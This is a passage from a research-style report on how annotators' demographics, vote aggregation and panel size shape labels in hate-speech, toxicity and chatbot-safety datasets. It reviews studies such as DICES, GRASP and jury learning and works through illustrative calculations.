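| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If the control pool called 20% of comments toxic, the LGBTQ pool would call slightly under 21% toxic. With 382,500 annotations, even a gap that small is statistically significant. Recruitment may also have made the pools more alike, because candidates had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions correctly and read an explanation for each one they missed. Although the questions left out ambiguous cases about the two identity groups, the screening still trained everyone on a common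 standard.

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Pei and Jurgens recruited 262 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race, and had each of them rate the offensiveness of 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black annotators rated the same comment 0.29 points higher on average than white annotators did. People aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Men and women differed by only 0.02 points, and education made no significant difference.

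A few individuals can produce gaps like these. Pei and Jurgens's regression allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some people being stricter than others. If a small group happened to include two very lenient people, the regression would treat their 100 ratings as 100 independent pieces of evidence about the group. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed the data with a separate baseline for each annotator and found that no demographic trait had a clear effect of its own.

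The true effects may not be zero, because Maurer and colleagues tested a very large number of possible influences at once, using a method that shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero. However, they found that the older the annotators were, the more their ratings rose with the number of hateful words in a comment.

*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) found larger gaps between groups in labels for Wikipedia comments. Women labelled 16.4% of comments toxic and men 12.1%. Native English speakers labelled 16.9% toxic and other annotators 11.8%. Liu and colleagues also measured how each annotator's labels compared with the majority's, then compared groups on that measure so that each annotator counted once, however many comments they had labelled. Age, gender and native language still made a significant difference in most of these comparisons,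 but education did not.

The evidence on gender is mixed. Women gave higher ratings than men in the Wikipedia data and to the anti-Black posts that Sap and colleagues used, but not in the representative sample. Gender also did not significantly affect labels in a study of sexist tweets, where one might expect the clearest gap.

The evidence on race also depends on how annotators are grouped. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports average scores from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a large collection of labelled comments. White annotators averaged 0.07 and non-white annotators 0.03, a negligible difference on a scale with a standard deviation of about 2.3. But "non-white" combines groups that may differ from white annotators in opposite directions. In Pei and Jurgens's data, Black annotators gave higher ratings than white annotators, and Hispanic annotators gave lower ones.

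### Large disagreements behind a small average

Suppose two pools of annotators each label 500 texts in the invented corpus as biased, but only 350 texts are on both lists. Both pools report a prevalence of 5%, and they agree on 97% of all texts. These averages don't show how much the pools disagree about which texts are biased. By either pool's labels, the other missed 150 of the 500 biased texts, or 30%, which is as high as the flagging model's miss rate.

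Goyal and colleagues found that the average ratings of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point, on a four-point scale, for 12.4% of comments. The LGBTQ and control pools differed by that much for 12.5%. The differences went in both directions about equally often, so they largely cancelled out. In one comment, the writer noted that a killer was black and his victims white, and added "Jus' sayin'". All five African American raters called it toxic, and no control rater did. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and no LGBTQ rater did.

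Some of this disagreement must be chance, because each average comes from only five people. If ratings of a comment typically varied by about one point around their mean, the averages of two random groups of five would differ by at least a point on more than a tenth of comments. On a comment that divides people evenly, two such groups would unanimously take opposite sides by chance about one time in 500, and the quoted examples come from the 100 largest differences among 25,500 comments.

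Of the comments on which the pools disagreed widely, 71% mentioned identities, compared with about 50% of those on which the pools' averages were equal. This is consistent with a real difference between the groups. But comments that mention identities may also divide people within each pool, so comparing the identity pools with randomly formed ones would be a stronger test.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, measured how far the ratings of each comment in four datasets formed separate peaks, such as many 1s and many 5s with little between. They then checked whether dividing annotators by a trait explained these peaks better than dividing them at random into groups of the same sizes. Dividing by gender or race consistently did. Differences were also larger between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious annotators.

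Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also confirmed that pooling comments can hide a divide. If men find one comment toxic and women find another toxic, the two groups' ratings look the same once the comments are combined. In the two datasets with only about five annotators per comment, some comments remained polarised however the annotators were divided, possibly because annotators whose backgrounds would have explained the split were missing. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that 20 annotators per comment are usually enough for a reliable analysis, far more than most datasets have.

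### How much of the disagreement demographics explain

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed labels for 6,920 English and Spanish tweets. Six people from a pool of 725 annotators in 45 countries had judged whether each tweet was sexist. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that demographic factors account for about 8% of the variance in the labels and the tweets' content for most of it.

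The 8% appears to be random variation alone and not a measure of demographics. In the body of the paper, it is what remains after the effects of tweets, annotators and languages, and the researchers attribute it to "demographic variables and residual error" together. But the paper gives variances of 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for individual annotators and 0.30 for language, and a logistic model, the standard kind for yes-or-no labels, adds a fixed variance of about 3.29 for random variation in single answers. These four numbers reproduce the reported split of 92.3% and 7.7% exactly.

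Tweets and individual annotators matter more, accounting for about 79% and 13% of this total, respectively. The 13% covers differences between annotators that remain after the model adjusts for gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, so people with the same demographic profile still disagreed a good deal.

Some demographic effects were still sizeable. Compared with white annotators, Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of labelling a tweet sexist, and Latino annotators had 0.46 times the odds. Annotators in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those in Europe. These effects multiply, so a Black annotator in Africa would have about a third of the odds of a white annotator in Europe, even though the effect of being Black, taken alone, is to raise the odds. Many of the Black annotators may live in Africa, which would make the separate effects of ethnicity and region hard to estimate.

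Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, looked only at variation between people who had judged the same text. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of that variation in any of three datasets, or more than 2.6% in two of them, including the one Pei and Jurgens built. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, and overall agreement was 63% to 71%.

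Demographics also poorly predict how a new annotator will label text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on ratings from 2,614 American annotators in five tasks, including rating offensiveness and the safety of chatbot conversations. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education barely improved predictions for people whose ratings were not in the training data. For people whose ratings were, adding an identification number for each person helped far more than adding those traits.

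The traits did help with some familiar annotators, mainly those whose combination of traits was unique in the data. That combination was enough to identify them, and the model had evidently learned individuals' habits instead of general links between demographics and ratings. The result comes mostly from one 8-billion-parameter model, so a stronger model might learn more from the traits. It also leaves out politics and beliefs, which mattered most in the study of anti-Black posts.

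A real difference between groups can still be no help in predicting a person's label. Suppose 40% of group A and 50% of group B would call a text biased, and the groups are equally large. Without knowing a person's group, the best guess is "not biased", which is right 55% of the time. Knowing the group doesn't improve this, because the same guess is still best for group A, where it is right 60% of the time, and no guess does better than 50% for group B, so the average is still 55%. Two people from the same group would agree 51% of the time on average, and two from different groups 50%.

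Yet a survey of 1,000 people from each group would show the ten-point gap clearly. Wang and colleagues explain that a person's label combines a baseline for the text, a shift related to the person's demographics, and individual variation. Averaging the labels of *n* people divides the variance from individual variation by *n* but leaves the demographic shift. The make-up of a pool can therefore matter even when demographics are a poor guide to what a particular member of a group will say.

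### Why background affects a label

Most of these studies recorded the annotators' backgrounds and then inferred why their labels differed, so the evidence for each proposed cause is weaker than the evidence that the labels differed.

One likely cause is that some annotators have been targets of bias themselves. The remark about the black killer contains no insult, but someone who has often heard such remarks can recognise the suggestion that black people are violent. Black annotators were also more likely to label tweets sexist, which Mohammadi and colleagues attribute to experience of racism and sexism combined. They did not ask annotators about such experiences, so this remains an interpretation.

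Familiarity with a group's speech often prevents false alarms. Readers who use "queer" about friends are less likely to treat the word as an insult, and those who grew up with African American English are less likely to read its grammar as aggressive. Political beliefs can also affect these judgements. Conservative annotators in the study by Sap and colleagues were more likely to find African American English toxic, which may reflect unfamiliarity with the dialect, attitudes towards its speakers, or both.

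Language fluency is easier to overlook, but in the Wikipedia data the gap between native and non-native speakers was the largest of the four that Liu and colleagues measured. An annotator may know the dictionary meaning of every word in a comment and still miss the contempt. Of the 302 people who labelled English tweets in the sexism data, only 73 lived in English-speaking countries.

Annotators from the same country can also differ. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a test of hate speech detection in Southeast Asian languages, used Indonesian annotators from Jakarta and Surabaya. Those from Jakarta found the everyday word "dan" ("and") too formal for an online post, but those from Surabaya didn't. The annotators also reported that some insults in the English templates don't translate, and that the same sentence can carry a different sentiment depending on which group it names.

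### Annotators in different countries

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) tested whether country matters by having people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, judge the same set of 4,554 English comments. Each of the 4,309 participants rated 40 comments, and at least three people from each region rated each comment. Half of the comments came from a sample chosen to provoke disagreement.

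Labels from China, Brazil and Egypt differed significantly from the rest. Davani and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire on six moral values, such as care, loyalty and purity. They conclude that regional differences in ratings are connected to these values, which also vary among people from the same region. D3CODE had the largest demographic effect of the three datasets that Wang and colleagues analysed, but this was only the 6.2% mentioned earlier.

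Participants could also answer "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this for about 6% of comments, and people in sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China for about 2%. Weak English would produce the opposite pattern, and everyone in the sample had reported good English. Some people may be more willing to admit confusion. Many projects discard such answers, which would remove a larger share of women's labels (5%) than men's (3%).

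The English requirement limits what the study shows about differences between countries. Fluent English speakers in Egypt or China are not typical of people there, and a comment written for an American audience may lack the references that would divide readers in those countries. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) partly addresses this problem. Its 1,580 posts include 600 gathered from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa, and annotators in those four countries and the United States labelled the full set.

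*GENDIS* (2026) instead used local annotators to label 3,200 YouTube comments for each of India, Kenya and Nigeria. This gives annotators the context they need, but comparing the countries cannot separate differences between annotators from differences between comments. The researchers also acknowledge that their small panels cannot represent whole countries. In all three countries, annotators agreed more often on whether a comment concerned gender than on whether it was negative, positive or neutral.

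People from the same country also disagree with each other. When Tonneau and colleagues had annotators label tweets from English-speaking countries as hateful, offensive or neutral, agreement within each country averaged 0.57 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Researchers could therefore learn little about national differences from one annotator per country.

### How narrow existing pools are

Researchers often cannot check whether annotators' backgrounds affected a dataset's labels, because its creators did not describe the annotators. Pei and Jurgens cite a 2020 review which found that only 12 of 63 offensive-language datasets included detailed information about their annotators. Reporting may have improved since, but researchers still use many of the older datasets for training and testing.

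Where information about annotators' backgrounds exists, it often shows that groups are unevenly represented. Arhin and colleagues found that 80% of annotators identified as white in SBIC, one of the datasets used to audit commercial moderation services. They also found that 17.4% of Black annotators had disagreed with the final label at least once, compared with 12% of white annotators. Those shares depend partly on how many texts each person labelled, so they are only weak evidence that Black annotators were overruled more often.

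In HateXplain, another dataset from that audit, one person contributed to the labels of 5,730 texts, or 28% of the total. One annotator's habits can therefore affect a large part of a benchmark, even one with a published count of 253 annotators.

Even a pool of annotators that mirrors the population can leave most texts without an annotator from a small group. African Americans make up about 13% of the US population, so if three people chosen at random label each text, about 65% of the texts will have no African American annotator. For a smaller group, such as trans people, the percentage of texts without an annotator from that group would be much higher.

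Newer projects often rely on even fewer people. For *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), three postgraduate computer science students per language labelled 10,193 tweets in English, Urdu and Spanish. They were native speakers and discussed how insults, such as the Urdu word for "dog", differ between languages. This helps them interpret the language, but they all shared a field of study and a level of education. In other projects, the researchers label the text themselves. Arhin and four colleagues did this in their relabelling exercise, and two of the researchers who studied the commercial moderation services classified the services' errors.

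A narrow pool of annotators matters less for some tasks. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), all the human labels came from professionals based in North America with at least a bachelor's degree. They compared chatbot answers with correct reference answers, and their agreement was 0.79. In the representative sample that rated offensive Reddit comments, agreement was only 0.29 on a similar scale. Training and expertise explain part of that gap, but checking answers also depends less on background, since most readers can tell whether an answer gives the right date.

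### Whether targeted groups are the better judges

One response to narrow annotator pools is to have Black annotators judge text about Black people, gay annotators judge text about gay people, and so on. Whether this gives better labels depends on what the labels are supposed to measure. If they measure whether a text demeans people in their own eyes, those people's reactions are direct evidence, and outsiders can only guess at them. But any careful reader who understands the text can judge whether it breaks a written rule, such as a ban on generalisations about age, regardless of the reader's own age.

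Many definitions mix the two. Perspective's definition of toxicity, which Goyal and colleagues gave their raters, depends partly on whether a comment would drive people away. A control rater judging a comment that attacks gay people has to imagine how a gay reader would react, whereas a gay rater can draw on experience. Goyal and colleagues also argue that it is fair to give the people whom abuse harms most a say in what counts as abuse. That argument would hold even if those people's labels were no more accurate than anyone else's.

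Accuracy is harder to compare because the correct answers must come from outside the pools. Goyal and colleagues trained a separate model on each pool's labels and tested all three on existing datasets. On HateCheck, the LGBTQ pool's model ranked a toxic text above a harmless one 79% of the time, against 75% for the control pool's model and 71% for the African American pool's. On Civil Comments, the LGBTQ pool's model did worst, at 87%, against 90% and 91% for the other two. These test labels also came from particular people, so the results don't show which pool was right.

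Belonging to one targeted group doesn't make someone an expert on another. The model trained on the African American pool's labels was better than the control model at telling harmless comments containing "muslim" from toxic comments without the word, but worse at the same task with "gay" and "queer". Many texts also target several groups at once, so it is unclear whose judgement should count.

The strongest evidence against relying on community membership alone comes from reclaimed slurs, where inside knowledge ought to help most. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that their own community had partly reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement among members of the same community was not far above chance, at 0.06 for the slur aimed at Black people, 0.15 for the one aimed at LGBTQ people and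 0.21 for the one aimed at women. Agreement on whether to report a post was only slightly higher when annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the community (0.18) than when they had to assume that the writer did not (0.15).

In interviews, annotators connected their judgements to family, upbringing and past encounters with the words. The sample was small, and it was unusual because Chance and colleagues recruited through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers. The annotators received no training and some were not native English speakers, so part of the disagreement may come from interpreting the task differently. But the result fits the wider finding that people with the same demographic traits often disagree.

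Some members of marginalised communities may also be poor judges of bias against their own group because, as Goyal and colleagues point out, they can hold prejudices about it themselves. Hiring activists or specialists doesn't guarantee reliable labels either. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets in language associated with Black writers as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets in language associated with white writers.

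Sending every attack on gay people to gay annotators would also burden them, because they would have to read far more abuse about themselves than anyone else in the pool. Goyal and colleagues capped comments that Perspective scored as probably toxic at 30% of the total, and offered raters a chatroom for support.

On balance, the evidence supports including members of a targeted group among the annotators of text about that group, especially when a label depends on coded insults, dialect or the effect on readers. It doesn't support treating one member's answer as the group's view. Three gay annotators would be better informed than most when labeling a post about gay people, but they may well disagree about a reclaimed slur.

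## How votes are combined and what a broader pool adds

Recruiting more members of a targeted group changes the reference labels only if their votes can change the result. Most projects combine votes by majority, so the labels can leave out a view held by most of a small group.

### How a majority vote removes a minority judgement

Suppose 80% of the group that a text targets would call it biased, and 30% of everyone else would. If group members make up 20% of the annotator pool, a randomly chosen annotator calls the text biased with probability

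*p* = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40.

Three annotators return the verdict "biased" when at least two of them vote for it, which happens with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.35.

| Annotator pool | One annotator says "biased" | Majority of three says "biased" |
|---|---|---|
| No group members | 30% | 22% |
| 20% group members | 40% | 35% |
| 50% group members | 55% | 57% |
| Only group members | 80% | 90% |

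About half of trios from the 20% pool (0.8³, or 51%) contain no member of the group. The other two annotators can outvote a single member, so a trio with exactly one group member labels text "biased" only 43% of the time.

Hiring more annotators from the same pool further lowers the chance of a "biased" verdict, to 15% with 25 annotators and 2% with 101. The labels also become more reliable. Two separate panels of three agree on this text 54% of the time, while two panels of 101 agree 96% of the time. Larger panels are an improvement if the label is meant to record what the pool as a whole thinks, but they don't make it a more valid record of whether the text demeans the people it targets, because four in five of those people say it does.

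Suppose 100 of the 500 biased texts in the invented corpus divide readers in this way, and the flagging model catches 70 of them. Trios from the 20% pool will label about 65 of the 100 as unbiased, so about 45 of the model's correct flags will count as false alarms. Its measured precision falls from 42% to 37%, even if the annotators label every other text correctly. A developer who adjusts the model to fit these labels will train it to leave such texts unflagged.

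### Keeping the distribution, or a rate for each group

A tester can record the share of annotators who called a text biased, such as 40%, instead of taking a vote, and then compare that share with how often a model calls it biased. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) uses the majority label for items on which people agree and, for the others, compares the distribution of human labels with a model's average answer over five runs.

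One of its measures is the Brier score, the squared difference between the share of people who call a text biased and the share of a model's runs that do. If 40% of people call a text biased and the model does so in two runs out of five, the score is a perfect 0. A model that answers "not biased" every time scores 0.16, and one that always answers "biased" scores 0.36. The measure therefore penalizes a model for always giving the same answer about a text that divides people.

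Distributions require more annotators, since three votes can only give shares of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. They also don't show who disagreed. A share of 40% could come from the text above, or from one that 40% of every group would call biased. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that a designer who has to settle a disagreement needs to know how many people disagree, who they are and why they disagree.

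Reporting a separate rate for each group distinguishes the two cases. The rates are 80% and 30% for the first text, and 40% and 40% for the second. This requires a project to ask annotators about their backgrounds and have enough members of each group label the text. Ten annotators from a pool in which the group makes up 20% include two group members on average, too few to estimate the group's rate reliably. With so few, a project can still report the group's overall rate across a thousand texts, but not its rate for any one text.

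### Choosing a jury's composition

Gordon and colleagues built a system that lets its user decide whose votes count. It works in four steps:

1. A model learns how each annotator in a dataset labels text, using the person's past labels and stated background.
2. The user fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by specifying traits such as gender, race or politics.
3. For a new comment, the system draws 100 juries that fit the specification, predicts every juror's toxicity score from 0 to 4, and averages the scores within each jury.
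4. The median of the 100 jury averages becomes the verdict.

The jurors are predictions of how real annotators would vote, so the method depends on the accuracy of those predictions. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 comments labelled by 17,280 people, with five labels per comment. A standard classifier, which predicts the same score for every annotator, missed individual annotators' scores by 0.90 points on average. Its error was 0.87 for white annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. The jury model's error was 0.61 overall, 0.60 for white annotators and 0.65 for Black annotators.

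A version given annotators' groups but not their individual labelling habits had an error of 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from modelling individuals, which fits the earlier evidence that demographics predict a person's labels poorly. As a result, the system works best for people whose labels it already has, and a user who wants a jury of people missing from the dataset still has to recruit them.

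Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord, to each compose a jury, and analysed 16 of the answers. The annotators who labelled each comment in the original dataset were, on average, 74% white. Compared with those annotators, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, mainly those on which annotators had disagreed most.

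The 13.6% comes from a comparison that changes both the model and the makeup of the jury. The standard classifier and the jury system would probably disagree on some comments even if the jury's makeup matched that of the original annotators. Running the jury system twice, once with each makeup, would isolate the effect of a more diverse jury.

### Who chooses the weights

One objection to composing a jury is that it lets whoever runs the system choose the answer. A platform could, for example, leave out the group that a comment targets. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a company could blame the jury for decisions the company is responsible for.

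Gordon and colleagues reply that every classifier already has weights. Under majority voting, the weights depend on who is recruited, often without anyone deciding that three quarters of the votes should come from white annotators. Explicit weights can at least be criticised and changed. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish the composition of their juries and let the public try out others. They compare this with American courts, where one side can object if the other removes jurors on impermissible grounds such as race. A community could also choose its own jury instead of leaving the choice to an engineer.

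This is a good argument against hidden weights, but it doesn't show which weights are right. Thirteen of the moderators said they had aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten had given priority to the groups that the sample comments targeted. These principles can lead to opposite verdicts. For the text that 80% of group members and 30% of others call biased, a jury of twelve that mirrors the 20% pool has two group members and produces 4.6 "biased" votes on average, short of a majority. A jury with six group members produces 6.6. At least five are needed for an average majority, with 6.1 votes.

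Gordon and colleagues' system can search for the smallest change in a jury's composition that would reverse its verdict, which they call a *counterfactual jury*. An auditor could use this search to avoid settling on one set of weights. The auditor can count the texts that keep their label under every reasonable jury and report the others as contested.

### Measuring which groups differ

No project can recruit annotators from every possible group, so it needs to know which differences between groups matter for its task. Datasets with three to five labels per text are poorly suited to showing this. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection made for the purpose. Its texts are conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers, so it covers misinformation and dangerous advice as well as bias.

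The DICES dataset has two parts. DICES-990 has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from annotators in India and the United States. DICES-350 has 350 conversations, each rated by all 123 of its American annotators. They answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a "yes" to any of them marked it as unsafe.

The researchers then removed 19 of the 123 annotators for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Those removed included 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latino annotators. The removals may all have been justified, but they show that a quality filter can change the balance of a carefully recruited pool.

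A company's safety experts had also labelled the 350 conversations. The annotators' majority label differed from the experts' label on 34% of them, and in most of these cases (30% of all conversations) the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". So a broad pool doesn't necessarily produce stricter labels, especially when the labels are combined by majority vote.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, used the remaining 104 annotators to test which groups had a shared view of their own. Their method compares two kinds of agreement. *In-group cohesion* is agreement between pairs of annotators within a group. *Cross-group cohesion* is agreement between pairs with one person inside the group and one outside. The ratio is the *group association index*:

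group association index = in-group cohesion / cross-group cohesion.

For the divisive text above, two group members would give the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a member and a non-member 38% of the time (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7). The ratio is 1.8. Raw percentages like these are high whenever one label is very common, so the main GRASP results use a measure that corrects for chance:

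agreement = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

An index of 1 means that belonging to the group makes no difference. Below 1, members agree with outsiders more than with each other.

A *permutation test* then checks whether an index could be due to chance. The researchers kept each annotator's ratings together but shuffled the demographic profiles among annotators, recalculated the index, and repeated this many times. If few of the shuffled values are as extreme as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Unlike the regression on Reddit comments described earlier, this test accounts for some annotators being stricter than others.

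| Group in DICES-350 | Annotators | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Latino | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

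Among single traits, only race or ethnicity gave a significant index, and only for Latino annotators. Combining race with gender showed that white men agreed closely with each other, choosing "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". White women did not agree closely, which is why white annotators as a whole had an unremarkable index. An index above 1 therefore shows that a group has a shared view, but not that it is more sensitive to harm or better informed about it.

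These results are based on few people. Only the index for white men, of whom there were nine, remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues also rank traits by the highest index that any group reaches, which somewhat favours combined traits, because splitting a pool into more and smaller groups tends to raise the maximum by chance.

Some combinations of age and ethnicity included too few people to test. For example, only two people were white millennials. The two papers also give different age counts for the same 104 people. *DICES Dataset* lists 49 from Generation Z and 27 from Generation X or older, while the table in *GRASP* adds up to 34 and 42. The finding that age made no difference is therefore uncertain.

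A follow-up study had enough people to examine age and ethnicity together. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) had 630 annotators, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, rate about 1,000 AI-generated images. The index was 1.12 for Black annotators overall and 1.04 for Generation Z overall, but 1.38 for Black annotators from Generation Z and 1.29 for Black millennials. An auditor who checked age and ethnicity only separately would have underestimated how distinct these two groups' views were.

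Here the experts were often more lenient. For about a quarter of the images, most experts judged them safe but the broader pool judged them unsafe, and the disagreement was greatest for bias. Rastogi and colleagues see this as a possible gap in the experts' policy. Part of the disagreement could come from the scoring, which used the higher of each annotator's two ratings, one for harm to themselves and one for harm to others.

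Which groups stand out also depends on the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues ran the same analysis on an early version of the 21-country collection of offensive comments described earlier and found a significant index for most regions. People over 50 in the region around China had the highest index, 2.2. Their in-group cohesion was only 0.14, but the ratio was high because their agreement with everyone else was even lower, at 0.06. A group can therefore have a high index even if its members mostly disagree with each other.

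### More texts or more annotators per text

Thirty annotators per text cost ten times as much as three, so on a fixed budget, more annotators per text means fewer texts. The best split depends on the research question.

For an overall rate, such as prevalence, more texts are usually better. With *N* texts, *K* labels per text and *J* different annotators, the variance of the estimate is roughly

variance = *T*/*N* + *A*/*J* + *R*/(*NK*),

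where *T* is the variation between texts, *A* the variation in how strict annotators are, and *R* everything else. If the budget *NK* is fixed, spreading it over more texts reduces the first term and leaves the third unchanged. The second term falls only when more people take part.

Suppose a study can collect 1,000 labels, each from a different person. The share of people who would call a text biased averages 40% across texts, and the share for a given text typically differs from that average by 30 percentage points. Collecting one label on each of 1,000 texts estimates the average with a typical error of 1.5 points, while collecting ten labels on each of 100 texts gives a typical error of 3.2 points.

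Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that collecting one label each for more texts is better than taking a majority vote on fewer when the goal is to find out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the result requires a large enough budget and particular assumptions about the comparison. Dorner and Hardt also treat disagreement as noise around a correct label. But if most of the pool sincerely misses what a targeted group finds demeaning, labelling more texts will repeat the same error.

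One label per text also can't show which texts divide people. If 40% of people would call a text biased, the typical error in estimating that share is 28 percentage points with 3 annotators, 15 with 10 and 5 with 100. Researchers who want to know whether a model matches the range of human opinion need many more annotators per text.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) estimated how many annotators each text needs by simulating annotators whose scores followed the patterns in real datasets. They created one model that matched people perfectly and another with added errors, then checked how often a statistical test could tell them apart. When they measured the gap between a model's average score for each text and the human average, a test with 1,000 texts needed at least 25 annotators per text. When they only counted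 which model came closer on each text, adding texts helped more than adding annotators.

Later work gives a smaller total. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure for every dataset they tested, almost always with more than ten annotators per text. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of that work for Google, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual three to five annotators per text are often too few. But they recommend adding texts before adding annotators if the aim is only to match the majority vote.

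These simulations treated every label as coming from a new person. In practice, one annotator labels many texts, and a strict annotator is strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tracked individual annotators across texts. When they did this with the DICES conversations and the measure based on average scores, the adequate design with the fewest labels used 100 annotators per conversation instead of 40. For a set of toxic comments that annotators had labelled in batches of 20, the number of labels needed to compare models on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

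A budget of 1,000 labels is also enough only to detect large differences between models. For the DICES conversations, it was enough when the worse model had 30% of its answers scrambled. With 20% scrambled, the same measure needed 2,500 labels, and accuracy could not separate the models even with 50,000. At 100 labels per conversation, 1,000 labels cover only ten conversations. That may be enough to distinguish two simulated models, but not to show whether a real one misses bias against disabled people, immigrants or older workers.

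A pass-or-fail question needs fewer people per text. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether a model can replace a human annotator, compared panels of three and ten people on six datasets with low human agreement, including DICES-350. The two panel sizes gave the same result in 49 of 55 cases.

Adding annotators from the same pool does not correct for a group that is missing from it. Homan and colleagues state that their method estimates only the error from a limited sample, not from an unrepresentative one. An auditor of the invented corpus could therefore split the work. Three annotators would label each of the 825 flagged texts and the 500 unflagged ones in the sample. A larger, deliberately mixed panel of perhaps 40 would label 50 of these texts, chosen at random within each target group. The first part would give the error rates, and the second would show which groups of annotators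 would have labelled the texts differently. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest a similar approach, using a broad pool first to find out which traits matter and a more selective one afterwards.

### What a broader pool costs its members

Much of the extra work falls on small groups. Suppose the pool has 100 annotators, 20 of them members of the targeted group, and three people label each of the 825 flagged texts. If everyone does an equal share, each person labels about 25 texts. If group members must cast half the votes, each of them labels about 62 texts and everyone else about 15.

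Giving group members' votes more weight avoids the extra reading but makes the results less stable. If two of a panel's ten members belong to the group and together get half the weight, each holds a quarter of the total, so one unusual person can stand in for a whole community. By a standard formula, the weighted panel is only about as precise as six equally weighted votes.

Reading the texts can be unpleasant. Annotators for DICES-350 spent a median of two minutes on a conversation, or nearly 12 hours on all 350, many of which contained racist or otherwise harmful material. Labelling the set with 104 people took about 1,200 hours, whereas a panel of three would have taken about 35. The annotators received a warning about offensive content before they agreed to take part, and could stop at any time. An auditor can reduce the exposure by reserving seats for a group only on texts that concern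 it, as Gordon and colleagues suggest, but that group's annotators would then bear the burden described earlier.

A broader pool also requires people to disclose private facts such as their sexual orientation or religion. Removing names may not protect them, because a combination of traits can identify someone. According to the count in *GRASP*, DICES-350 includes two white millennials, so anyone who knows that one of them took part can narrow that person's answers down to two sets, and knowing their gender might show which set is theirs. Gordon and colleagues recommend warning annotators about this risk and studying *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to data or results so that nobody can tell whether a given person is included. The noise most distorts the figures for small groups, which a broader pool is meant to provide.

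## Whether models can stand in for missing annotators

Researchers who can't recruit a broad pool of annotators, or don't want to expose people to so much abusive text, sometimes use language models to supply the missing views. They can use a model's ordinary labels if these already match the missing group's, tell the model to answer as a member of that group, or take a vote among several models and hope that the errors cancel out.

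### Whose labels a model already matches

For *NLPositionality* (2023), Santy, Liang and colleagues recruited 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries through a website that offers people information about themselves instead of money. Of these, 484 judged whether texts from a set of 300 were hate speech. The researchers averaged each demographic group's answers to every text and correlated the averages with a system's labels. For GPT-4, the correlation was 0.38 for white annotators, 0.39 for Asian, 0.37 for Black and 0.31 for Latino. The gap between white and Black annotators was wider when other volunteers judged how acceptable various actions were, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.57. Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models align best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

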